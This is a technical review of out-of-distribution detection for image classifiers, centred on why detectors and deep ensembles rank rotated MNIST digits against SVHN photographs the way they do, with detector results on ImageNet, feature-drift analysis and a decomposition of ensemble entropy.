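An SVHN digit has unusual features and an unusual style, and the subtraction should largely cancel the style. It might help less with rotated digits, which keep MNIST's black background and brightness and differ mainly in stroke direction. With the shifted digits included, SEM scored 0.967 on notMNIST but averaged only 0.697 on the far group.

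#### Natural images

Results on photographs show the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues added ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 to the images that an ImageNet detector should accept, and the AUROC of most methods on near data fell by more than 10%. The AUROC for maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which groups the classes into a two-level hierarchy, fell the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best result, 0.697, came from combining the SHE detector with AugMix, which trains on altered images.

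The classifier's accuracy on the images that should be accepted also fell, from 76% to 54%. A perfect full-spectrum detector would have accepted all of these images, including the ones the classifier got wrong.

A new class often comes with a new style of photograph, so ordinary benchmarks mix the two kinds of shift. To separate them, the makers of *ImageNet-OOD* picked 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet itself came from. Yang and colleagues then tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives four of the nine, with the new classes as the group to flag:

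| Detector | Accept ordinary photographs | Accept ImageNet-R | Accept sketches | Failure detection with ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.761 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 | 0.689 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.318 | 0.671 |
| KNN (distance to the nearest training features) | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.263 | 0.527 |

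All nine detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 when the images to accept came from ImageNet-R or were sketches. They tended to score a sketch of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the nine, still had the highest AUROC in both cases, and it was also the best at failure detection.

One of their examples is similar to rotation because it changes only the geometry of the image. They zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that the classifier had recognised with nearly 100% confidence, and the confidence fell only to 98%. ViM rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

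They also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights, for which no image can be familiar. The detectors performed at chance on the new-class photographs, as they should, but rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Part of a detector's response to a shift can therefore come from simple image statistics rather than training. The same check on an untrained digit network would show how much of the separation between rotated digits and SVHN depends on training.

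Scores from features did worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet but better than an ensemble on rotated digits. These results are compatible because the two tests have different goals. On ImageNet, a detector fails if it responds more to a change in appearance than to a new class. The digit test has no new classes, and the SVHN photographs differ from the training digits in appearance far more than the rotated digits do, so the same sensitivity ranks the two shifts correctly. A good result on the digit test is therefore not evidence that a method would accept shifted images and still flag new classes.

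#### Results from 2026

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, study a stream of images in which known and unknown classes suffer the same corruption, such as fog over a whole street. Their method, DART, keeps two reference points in the network's features, one for known classes and one for unknown ones. To set them, it splits the first batch by softmax confidence and averages the features of each half. In later batches, it scores each image by its relative distance to the two points, then moves the points towards the averages of the new groups to follow the shift.

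With 15 kinds of severe corruption applied to ImageNet and five foreign datasets, DART's average AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.961 on clean images. ODIN, an older method, reached 0.800, and the maximum softmax probability reached 0.728. Two methods that rely on stored training features scored below chance. KNN dropped to 0.378, and ViM fell from 0.876 on clean images to 0.303.

The method does better when it processes known and unknown images together, and each batch in the main tests held equal numbers of the two. Its AUROC fell to 0.681 when all five foreign datasets were mixed in one stream. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images its AUROC was 0.777, below the 0.836 of a rival method, OODD. The setting also differs from the digit test, which rotates only the digits and leaves the photographs upright, whereas a tilted camera would rotate both.

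In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) present CoOD, a method that breaks objects into parts, such as the body and handle of a bucket, and checks whether the parts look right and fit together. On standard ImageNet tests, CoOD reached an AUROC of 0.962, against 0.902 for MCM, a common baseline for the same image-and-text model. The researchers also tested it with shifted images that it should accept, including ones from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles. Most methods did worse on this test, but the researchers describe CoOD as remaining competitive.

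The check on how parts fit together is well suited to rotation. Before measuring how far the parts are out of place, CoOD fits a spatial transformation, such as an affine map, between the test image and a training image. A rotation is an affine map, so turning a whole object should add little to the mismatch. But Liu and colleagues also list rotation and blurring as one option for making the foreign images they use to set the balance between the two checks. A rotated image can therefore be treated as unknown when they tune the method, and as a known object to accept when they test it.

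The best evidence on flagging shifted images comes from Gabetni and colleagues. Their method starts with a mixed pool of unlabelled original and shifted images. It treats the images closest to the training features as original and the farthest as shifted, then extends both groups from neighbour to neighbour. A small classifier then learns to tell the groups apart. Its AUROC was 0.979 on near shifts from ImageNet and 0.985 on far ones, compared with 0.845 and 0.967 for the strongest rival that learned from the same kind of pool. Half the images in these pools were shifted. When only 5% were shifted, the method's average AUROC was 0.916.

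Without such a pool, they found, ordinary detectors cannot reliably pick out near shifts. This and the finding that detectors are too sensitive to covariate shift can both be true if shifted images score between ordinary images and new classes, as the rotated digits do in the small model. The model is then uncertain enough about the shifted images for them to be confused with new classes, but their scores are still too close to those of ordinary images for detectors to flag them reliably.

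## Why does training on upright digits leave rotated digits half familiar?

A rotated digit looks like a training image in most respects, but its strokes point in directions that are rare in the training data. Researchers have measured how accuracy and uncertainty change with the angle of rotation. The explanations for those changes are mostly inferences, though a few experiments provide indirect evidence.

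### What rotation leaves unchanged

Rotation changes neither the width nor the brightness of the strokes, apart from small interpolation errors. The background stays black, and the edge of the image cuts off almost nothing. Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, attribute this lack of cropping to the black border around MNIST digits. SVHN photographs differ from the training images in all of these ways. Popescu, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also note that SVHN digits vary in orientation and are not handwritten.

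Geometry guarantees that rotation preserves these properties, but the claim that they keep a classifier's uncertainty low is an inference. One experiment supports it for stroke width. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) trained a LeNet classifier only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels and tested it on thicker ones. Its uncertainty, measured by the disagreement between dropout passes, was clearly higher on average for strokes above about 5 pixels. However, this score separated the thick digits from the thin ones with an AUROC of only 0.67, so stroke width alone had a modest effect. Contrast and background probably matter more for SVHN. Pasting rotated digits onto a mid-grey background would be a simple way to test this.

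### Slant in the training digits

Handwriting leans, so the training set already contains tilted strokes. Castro and colleagues measured the lean of each MNIST digit from the way its brightness is spread over the image:

$$\alpha = \arctan\!\left(-\frac{S_{12}}{S_{22}}\right).$$

Here $S_{22}$ is the vertical variance of the digit's bright pixels and $S_{12}$ is the covariance of their horizontal and vertical positions. A positive angle means a lean to the right. They plot the distribution of slant without giving a mean or standard deviation, but they describe the variation as so large that digit-recognition systems commonly straighten the digits first. The USPS mail digits have already been straightened, which leaves a slant of only about ±1 degree.

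Slant is not quite the same as rotation. It tilts the stem of a 4 but keeps the crossbar level, whereas rotation tilts both. For a small angle θ in radians, with $y$ pointing up, a point $(x, y)$ moves as follows:

$$\text{slant: } (x + \theta y,\; y), \qquad \text{clockwise rotation: } (x + \theta y,\; y - \theta x).$$

A small rotation is therefore a slant plus a tilt of the horizontal strokes. The training digits include slanted ones, but they include tilted horizontal strokes only to the extent that people write sloping crossbars, which this measure of slant ignores. A plain 1 has no crossbar, so rotating it slightly is nearly the same as slanting it.

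Classifiers tolerate small rotations. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) reports that turning a correctly recognised digit by up to 10 degrees either way generally made no difference. In the same experiments, the network misread 11 images of an 8 but recognised each of them at some other angle, though with so many angles to try, some of these successes may be luck. *Pruning Distorted Images in MNIST Handwritten Digits* (2023) attributes some errors on the ordinary test set to rotation, such as a 4 read as a 9 and a 6 read as a 0, so the natural tilt of handwritten digits seems to reach the limit of what a network can handle.

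Slant in the training digits may help a network tolerate small rotations, but this is still an inference, because pooling and convolution also make the network less sensitive to small displacements. Training a network on straightened digits would separate the two explanations. If slant helps, that network's accuracy should start to fall at smaller angles.

Slant may also make the direction of rotation matter. If a digit leans to the right, turning it clockwise adds to the lean, while turning it anticlockwise first straightens it. Thirty degrees clockwise may therefore be a bigger change than thirty degrees anticlockwise, so the result of Kotelevskii and colleagues' test could depend on the direction they used, which they don't state.

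### Why the features can drift

Quiroga and colleagues call a network $f$ invariant to a transformation $\varphi$ if $f(\varphi(x)) = f(x)$ for every image, and equivariant if the output changes predictably, so that $f(\varphi(x)) = \varphi'(f(x))$ for some smooth function $\varphi'$. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, since moving a digit sideways moves its features sideways, but it is not equivariant to rotation.

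Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right label on upright digits, so the loss doesn't directly constrain how the network represents rotated ones. Two networks with identical outputs on every training image have the same training loss, even if one correctly classifies a 4 rotated by 45 degrees and the other classifies it as a 9. Rotation can therefore shift a digit's features, including towards those of another class. If they exactly match the other class's features (feature collapse), a density score can't detect the rotation.

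This argument follows from how training works, and measurements fit it. In *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, an ensemble's average log-likelihood on digits rotated by 90 degrees was −5.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the right digit. Spreading the probability evenly over all ten digits would have scored −2.30, so the ensemble must often have given a wrong digit high probability instead.

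The method of estimating uncertainty has little effect on how fast accuracy falls. Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy dropped similarly for every method they tried as the shift increased. This would be expected if the cause lies in the training images, which all the methods shared.

### Accuracy by angle

The network in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* loses accuracy early. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) gives error rates at two angles for another standard network, which holds up much better:

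| Angle | *Function-Space Regularization* | *Subnetwork Inference* |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97% | – |
| 15° | about 90% (interpolated) | 98% |
| 30° | 72% | 90% |
| 45° | about 46% (interpolated) | – |
| 90° | 14% (ensemble) | – |
| 180° | over 30% (estimate from symmetry) | – |

The ensemble's accuracy was lowest at 100 degrees, at 12%, barely better than guessing, and had risen to 15% by 120 degrees. The estimate for 180 degrees assumes that the network can still classify an upside-down 0, 1 or 8 correctly. Those three digits make up 31% of MNIST's test images, and some 2s and 5s also remain recognizable after a half-turn.

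Accuracy averaged over all rotation angles is consistent with this curve. Quiroga and colleagues trained networks on upright digits, and these classified about 40% of randomly rotated digits correctly. The researchers attribute this partly to the symmetry of 0, 1 and 8 and partly to learned features that happen not to depend on orientation. A plain network in *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks* (2022), trained on only about 12,000 images, reached 32%.

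The gap between 72% and 90% accuracy at 30 degrees shows that the angle alone doesn't determine how unfamiliar a digit is to a network. Kotelevskii and colleagues rotated digits by 30 to 45 degrees so that the images would no longer look like the original data, but they acknowledge that many still resemble training images. Their classifier is probably closer in accuracy to the better of the two networks, in which case it still classified most digits correctly at 30 degrees.

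### A 4 turned step by step

Take the stem of a 4 and treat it as a straight stroke, 3 pixels wide and 20 long, that turns about its middle. The share of the turned stem's centre line that still lies inside the old stroke is

$$\frac{3}{20 \sin\theta},$$

or 100% where the formula gives more than 1. A real stem sits to the right of the image centre, so its overlap would shrink faster.

Suppose one filter in the first layer responds to changes in brightness from left to right and another to changes from top to bottom. Along the sides of the stem, their responses are proportional to cos θ and sin θ. Later layers combine these responses and detect where strokes meet. No simple formula gives the resulting logits, so the table uses assumed values for the gap between the logit of the 4 and that of its strongest rival, and leaves out the other eight digits.

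| Angle | Stem inside its old position | Left–right response | Top–bottom response | Assumed logit gap | Probability of 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 15° | 58% | 0.97 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 30° | 30% | 0.87 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.37 |
| 45° | 21% | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| 90° | 15% | 0.00 | 1.00 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

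When the 4 is rotated by 15 degrees, 42% of the stem has left its old position, but the filter that responded most strongly to it has lost only 3% of its response. At 30 degrees, that filter still gives 87% of its original response, while the other filter, which did not respond to the upright stem at all, is at half strength. The network receives much of the evidence for a 4, along with evidence that upright 4s never produced at that place.

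With these assumed gaps, entropy is highest near the angle where the prediction changes from 4 to another digit. By 90 degrees, entropy has fallen almost to its starting value, even though the prediction is now wrong. Between 30 and 45 degrees, this 4 would be close to the change, where its softmax score is most likely to be similar to that of an SVHN photograph.

### Why some digits change more than others

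Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, rotated single MNIST digits through the full circle. They pass each image through the network 100 times with dropout switched on and compute the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the predicted digit's probability. The uncertainty score is

$$u = \frac{10}{S}, \qquad S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1,$$

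with the absolute value of $S$ in the rare case that it is negative. The more the passes disagree for a given mean, the higher the score. Its median was 0.33 on ordinary test digits and 19.19 on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

A 0 scored low at every angle. A second digit's score spiked when the digit lay horizontal and was low whenever it clearly resembled a 1 or a 7. The third digit, a 4, kept a high score while upside down, and its score fell from almost 14 to 2 as it returned to upright. The turned 4 scored closer to clothing images than to a typical test digit. Hoblos and colleagues use the 4 as an example of high uncertainty even when the prediction is correct. But some unfamiliar images still score low. On digits with heavy noise, accuracy fell to 10% while the median score rose only to 0.53.

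Popescu and colleagues did the same with a 6. Their network replaces the usual activation functions with Gaussian processes, which return a mean and a variance and become more uncertain away from the training data. They compared it with three other detectors, DUQ, OVA-DM and OVNNI, and plotted each method's own uncertainty measure alongside its predictive entropy.

All four uncertainty measures rose between 40 and 160 degrees, fell around 180 degrees, where the 6 looks like a 9, and rose again between 240 and 320. Entropy followed the same pattern for the Gaussian-process network and OVNNI, but stayed nearly flat for DUQ and OVA-DM, so whether a rotated 6 looks uncertain depends on the score. The first rise begins at 40 degrees, inside the range that Kotelevskii and colleagues used, so their 6s may have been a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images.

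The low uncertainty near 180 degrees is reasonable as a measure of whether the image resembles a digit, but it is a failure if the original label still counts, because the network will confidently call the 6 a 9. Similarly, a slight anticlockwise turn makes a 7 look like a 1 as many people write it, with an upright stem and a top bar that slopes down to the left.

Averaging over all ten digits hides these differences. In *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks*, the proposed method's mean entropy is low at small angles and increases with rotation, but that increase could come from a few classes becoming very uncertain while the 0s hardly change.

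*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) confirms across a whole test set that the 0 is a special case. It trained a network on digits rotated by 90 and 270 degrees and tested it on upright ones. With ordinary training, the network did fairly well on 0s but poorly on every other digit.

*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) lists both 6 and 9 and 2 and 5 as pairs that rotation makes ambiguous. This is less convincing for 2 and 5, at least in their printed forms, because a 5 resembles a mirror image of a 2, and rotation can't turn a shape into its mirror image unless the shape has mirror symmetry.

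### Training with rotations

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which adds randomly rotated copies of the digits to the training data. Quiroga and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network this way, using rotations of any angle. Accuracy on upright digits fell by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and the networks classified rotated digits nearly as well as upright ones. The main drawback was longer training.

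The alternative is to build tolerance to rotation into the network. In the example of the 4, both filter responses change with the angle, but the sum of their squares does not, since $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$. *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks* builds its layers from combinations of image derivatives that are also unchanged by rotation. Some other designs apply each filter at several orientations and keep the strongest response, while others estimate the digit's orientation and turn it upright before classifying it.

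How well this works without any rotated training images varies a lot. Four types of network are compared here by their error on digits rotated through the full circle:

| Network | Training images | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | upright only | 67.9% |
| Plain convolutional | upright, with random rotations added | 6.1% |
| Differential invariants | upright only | 2.5% |
| Sorted convolution | upright only | 5.0% |
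| Earlier rotation-invariant designs | upright only | 12% to 20% |

*Sorted Convolutional Network for Achieving Continuous Rotational Invariance* (2023) reports the result for sorted convolution, which sorts the pixel values around each point so that their order no longer depends on the angle. *Rotation invariant CNN using scattering transform for image classification* (2021) reports the range in the last row. So a plain network loses most of its accuracy because it has neither rotated training examples nor a design that handles rotation, and adding either one restores most of it.

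It is less clear whether a special design still helps once the training set contains rotations. Quiroga and colleagues found no significant gain from two such designs. But *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) cites errors of 5.0% for a plain network and 2.3% for one with rotated copies of its filters, both trained on rotated digits. The amount of data may explain the difference, because the second comparison used the rotated dataset of Larochelle and colleagues, which has far fewer training images than ordinary MNIST. Quiroga and colleagues also mention an older design that beat augmentation only with fewer than 10,000 training images.

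#### The cost of confusing 6 with 9

A network that ignores all rotations must give a 6 the same probabilities upright and upside down. If a 9 has the same shape as the upside-down 6, the network cannot classify both correctly. *Sorted Convolutional Network for Achieving Continuous Rotational Invariance* offers this as one reason why its plain baseline, with 99.43% accuracy, beat every rotation-invariant network on upright digits. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) avoids the problem by leaving out the 9s.

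The confusion also appears in training without labels. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) grouped digits by rotation-invariant features and found low accuracy for 6 and 9. Removing the 9s raised overall accuracy significantly and, less predictably, accuracy for 2.

Even so, networks can usually tell rotated 6s from rotated 9s. The two digits make up about a fifth of MNIST, so a network that could not tell them apart would misread about 10% of the images. The best network listed in *Differential invariants for SE(2)-equivariant networks*, trained on rotated digits, has an error of 0.68% over all ten classes. Most handwritten 6s and 9s must therefore differ in more than orientation, perhaps because many people write a 9 with a straight stem and a 6 with a curved one. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*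 found that half-turns reduced consistency on these two digits by only 2 to 3%, less than expected. In house numbers, however, 6s and 9s are usually indistinguishable once rotated, according to *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020).

A network that ignores only moderate rotations avoids most of the conflict. *Learning Invariant Weights in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks that were invariant to a fixed range of rotations. Their accuracy on upright digits was 96.8% for a range of 5 degrees, 98.1% for 45 and 90 degrees, and 97.2% for 175 degrees. Some tolerance helps even with upright digits, presumably because handwriting tilts, but tolerating nearly every angle lowers accuracy by about a point compared with 45 or 90 degrees. Networks that learned the range from the data reached 98.0% to 98.4%.

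Either remedy would change the comparison with SVHN. A perfectly rotation-invariant network gives a rotated digit the same score as its upright original, so separating rotated digits from SVHN photographs would be no harder than separating upright ones. But the AUROC for telling upright digits from rotated ones would drop to 0.5, so the score would not warn a user whose scanner was tilted.

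## How does an ensemble score a rotated digit, and why might it confuse one with SVHN?

To build a deep ensemble, researchers train $M$ networks of the same design on the same images. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. The members end up about equally accurate on ordinary test digits, but nothing in training makes them agree on images unlike the training set. For a new image, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities for each digit $k$ and takes the entropy of the average:

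$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k.$$

Kotelevskii and colleagues used this score with five networks.

### Splitting the score in two

The entropy of the average is exactly the sum of the members' mean entropy and a term $I$ for their disagreement:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + I, \qquad I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}.$$

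The term $I$ is the mutual information between the predicted digit and the choice of network. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities, and it cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 1.61 nats for five networks. A five-member ensemble can therefore score above 1.61 nats only if some of its members are unsure on their own.

Many researchers call the mean entropy aleatoric and the disagreement epistemic. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025) note in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* that this additive split has recently been criticized. Rotated digits give one reason to doubt it. A neat 7 turned by 40 degrees has little real ambiguity, but a network trained on upright digits may still divide its probability between several answers. Under the split, that uncertainty is classed as aleatoric, although training on rotated digits would remove it.

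Papers that report results for "a deep ensemble" do not always use the same score. Kotelevskii and colleagues used the total. *Detecting unusual input to neural networks* (2020), which also built ensembles of five and included MNIST among its datasets, used the mean entropy. According to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, either the total or the disagreement could be used to detect foreign images, but much of the literature considers only the total and the related confidence score.

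### How a digit can outscore a photograph

The most likely explanation for the ensemble's weaker result on rotated digits is that its score measures disagreement about the label rather than distance from the training data. This is an inference, because Kotelevskii and colleagues did not publish the individual scores or the members' predictions.

The simplest case has five members that each put all their probability on one digit. Suppose that three of them read a rotated digit as a 4 and two read it as a 9. The averaged probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is

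$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.67.$$

Now suppose four members classify an SVHN photograph as an 8 and one classifies it as a 3. The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is only 0.50. The ensemble ranks the rotated digit as more uncertain than the photograph, which is the wrong order for this test. If all five members had classified the photograph as an 8, its entropy would have been 0, the same as for an ordinary digit.

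Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so a photograph that matches every digit poorly can still get a confident label. All five networks could well give it the same label. For example, a dark shape in the middle of a mid-grey background might score higher as an 8 than as any other digit in all five. Averaging their probabilities cannot recover the overall level of the logits. DDU and NUQ use the logits before softmax, so they can still detect that the values are unusual.

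Rotated digits, in contrast, seem well suited to producing conflict. Suppose five networks start to classify a rotated 4 as a 9 at 34, 37, 40, 43 and 46 degrees. At 38 degrees, three networks output 4 and two output 9, so the score is 0.67. By 50 degrees all five output 9 and the score is back to 0, although the digit is now further from anything in the training set. The score is highest at angles where some networks have switched and others have not. Accuracy falls quickly between 30 and 45 degrees, the range in the experiment, so many digits there are probably close to an angle where the networks change their answers.

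The score's upper limit of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, matters less, because AUROC depends only on order and the limit leaves ample room above 0.67 for photographs that confuse the networks more. But two images that both spread the probability evenly over the ten digits get the same maximum score, even if one is much stranger, whereas a density score has no such limit.

Real members are rarely certain, so four cases are worth comparing:

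| Image | Members' predictions | Mean entropy | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 4 | three sure of 4, two sure of 9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Rotated 4 | all give 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 9 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Photograph | four sure of 8, one sure of 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph | all give 0.1 to every digit | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The total correctly ranks the evenly spread photograph above both rotated digits, but it ranks the photograph that splits the vote four to one below both. So the explanation holds only if there are a fair number of photographs on which most members confidently agree, or at least hesitate between only two or three digits.

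### Do networks stay confident on house numbers?

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) give reasons to think that such photographs are uncommon. They ask why softmax confidence detects foreign images as well as it does, when in theory it can be high anywhere far from the training data.

The layout of the final layer is part of the explanation. Each class has a weight vector, and in trained networks these vectors have similar lengths and their directions are spread roughly evenly. With $K$ classes, the ideal angle between any two vectors has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, so for ten digits the angle is about 96 degrees. This layout leaves a large region between the classes where no class gets a high probability.

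The other part is what they call filtering. A network learns to extract the features that distinguish its classes and to ignore the rest. A foreign image rarely contains those features in a familiar combination, so its activations in the final hidden layer tend to be weak or to point between the class directions. Let $\lVert z \rVert$ be the length of this activation vector and $\theta$ its angle to the closest class direction. If the layout is ideal, the weight vectors have length 1 and all the other classes are equally far away, the highest probability is

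$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\big[-\lVert z \rVert\big(\tfrac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\big)\big]}.$$

In a small network trained on three MNIST digits, the examples shown from the training classes had lengths of 8 to 10 and cosines of about 0.65. Clothing images from Fashion-MNIST had lengths of 1.3 to 3.9, and most had cosines near 0.25. For ten classes, a length of 9 and a cosine of 0.65 give a probability of 0.99. A length of 2 and a cosine of 0.25 give a probability of 0.19 and an entropy of 2.27, which is almost the maximum.

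If SVHN photographs produce results like those for the clothing images, each ensemble member will give them an uncertain prediction, and their total uncertainty should be much higher than that of a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The formula cannot represent the prediction for such a digit, because it treats the nine classes other than the top one as equally likely.

Pearce and colleagues also measured the separation directly by training a ResNet-18, a fairly deep convolutional network, on MNIST and testing it on upright digits and SVHN. Averaged over five runs, the AUROC was 0.992 for the single network's entropy and 0.997 for a density score on its features. These results agree with the easy half of Kotelevskii and colleagues' experiment, where entropy did well and density did slightly better.

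However, an AUROC of 0.992 against upright digits does not require the photographs to have high entropy. Most upright digits score close to 0, so a photograph with an entropy of 0.3 would rank above nearly all of them, but below a rotated digit that splits the ensemble's vote. Similarly, in Pearce and colleagues' theory, a foreign image counts as correctly placed if it is more uncertain than nearly all of the training data, for example 95% of it. It would need to be more uncertain still to rank above rotated digits, which they did not test.

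Pearce and colleagues also found stronger filtering in deeper networks. When they added convolutional layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other dataset as foreign, accuracy soon levelled off, but the AUROC kept improving. The digit network of Kotelevskii and colleagues has only three convolutional layers, so it may confidently label more photographs than a ResNet-18 does. Its 99% accuracy does not rule this out. In another experiment by Pearce and colleagues, freezing the final weights in a poor layout left accuracy on three digit classes above 99% but cut the AUROC against clothing from about 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.74.

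The filtering account therefore makes the four-to-one photograph look less typical, but it does not rule out the explanation. Rotated digits should also produce weaker activations, because their strokes point in unusual directions. A typical photograph probably loses more of the familiar features than a typical rotated digit, but some overlap between the two groups is enough to worsen the ensemble's curve.

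### Uncertain about the label, or from somewhere else?

A classifier's uncertainty measures doubt about which known label fits an image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is different from whether the image comes from another distribution. An image from the training distribution can have several plausible labels, and an image from another distribution can fit one label very well.

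They tested the first possibility with ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given more than one correct label. These photographs come from the same source as the training images, but their uncertainty was clearly higher than that of other ordinary photographs. Logit-based scores barely separated them from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. This is the closest parallel to a rotated digit that splits the vote, because a conflict between known labels makes an image look out-of-distribution.

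To test for the opposite error, they used pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class. The networks were as confident about these as about ordinary photographs, and every score did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart. Across 14 models and several foreign datasets, a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted more than 60% of the foreign ones on average.

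Ensembles are meant to help because their members can disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects how little data the model has seen. With unlimited training data from the original source, all members would converge on the same function and stop disagreeing, even though images from other sources would still exist. They illustrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that has a probability distribution over its last-layer weights. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed, and detection of images from other sources got worse until it approached that of a single fixed classifier.

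The objection is right about the limit but may matter little for digits. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST and made them up to 128 times wider. The average gap in disagreement between clothing images and digits shrank from 0.188 to 0.100 nats, but the AUROC of the disagreement rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848. Disagreement can shrink a great deal and still rank images in the same order. The results were less reassuring for photographs, where Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged each group and measured the disagreement between the averages. The averages of larger groups disagreed less, and the AUROC against SVHN also fell.

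The distinction between label uncertainty and foreignness fits the digit test well, because both groups of images show the ten known digits. A classifier that learned to read house numbers would become confident about them, which would make its entropy worse at detecting them. But Li and colleagues criticise feature-based scores just as strongly, so their argument alone cannot explain why DDU and NUQ did better than the ensemble. Explaining that result requires the narrower claim that, for this network and these images, the SVHN photographs stand out more in the logits than in the label probabilities.

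### Scoring by disagreement

Separating the disagreement between members from the rest of the ensemble's score would test the explanation. If rotated digits score high because members confidently predict different digits, the disagreement will be high as well, and scoring by disagreement alone will not help. If each member divides its probability between the same two digits in the same way, the disagreement will be low and the rotated digits will drop in the ranking. This will improve the AUROC only if the SVHN photographs still produce disagreement.

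The second condition may fail. In an informal note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) asked what happens when the members get better at recognising that an image is foreign and give every class a nearly equal probability. They then stop disagreeing, as in the last row of the table of four cases, and the strangest photographs get the lowest scores.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this effect at a larger scale. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and averaged the AUROC over nine foreign datasets:

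| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 0.860 |
| Entropy of the average, five networks | 0.882 |
| Mean of the five entropies | 0.881 |
| Disagreement between the five | 0.835 |

Disagreement did worse than a single network. Unfamiliar images made each member's prediction uncertain, which limits how much the predictions can differ. The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images selected because a trained network misclassifies them with high confidence, where disagreement was the best of these four scores. Disagreement may therefore help with rotated digits only if the SVHN photographs also tend to draw confident wrong answers.

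The table also suggests a different reason why ensembles usually work. The mean of the five entropies ignores disagreement but does as well as the total. Xia and Bouganis conclude that each member is a detector with its own errors, and averaging cancels some of them. That benefit shrinks when the members make the same errors. All five digit networks were trained on the same upright images, so they may all be uncertain about the same rotated digits, in which case averaging would not correct the ranking.

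Among these studies, only Kirsch's compares the two scores directly on digits. Entropy separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST slightly better than disagreement at every width, with an AUROC of 0.833 against 0.824 for the narrowest networks and 0.851 against 0.848 for the widest. This is only weak evidence that changing the score would not have solved the ensemble's problem, because the test used clothing instead of house numbers, no rotated digits, and networks without convolutional layers. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* offers a reason for entropy's small lead: total entropy can separate the groups better when the ordinary images have little ambiguity, as in a carefully selected dataset.

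The exact measure of disagreement probably makes little difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) ranked genomic samples by mutual information and by the standard deviation of the members' probabilities. For ensembles and Bayesian networks, the two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.86 to 0.98.

### Adding members

Five confident votes can produce only seven different scores, from 0 when all agree to 1.61 when all differ. Many images will therefore get the same score, and the ranking of the rest depends partly on the random seeds. A larger ensemble would reduce this noise but would not correct a bias in the votes.

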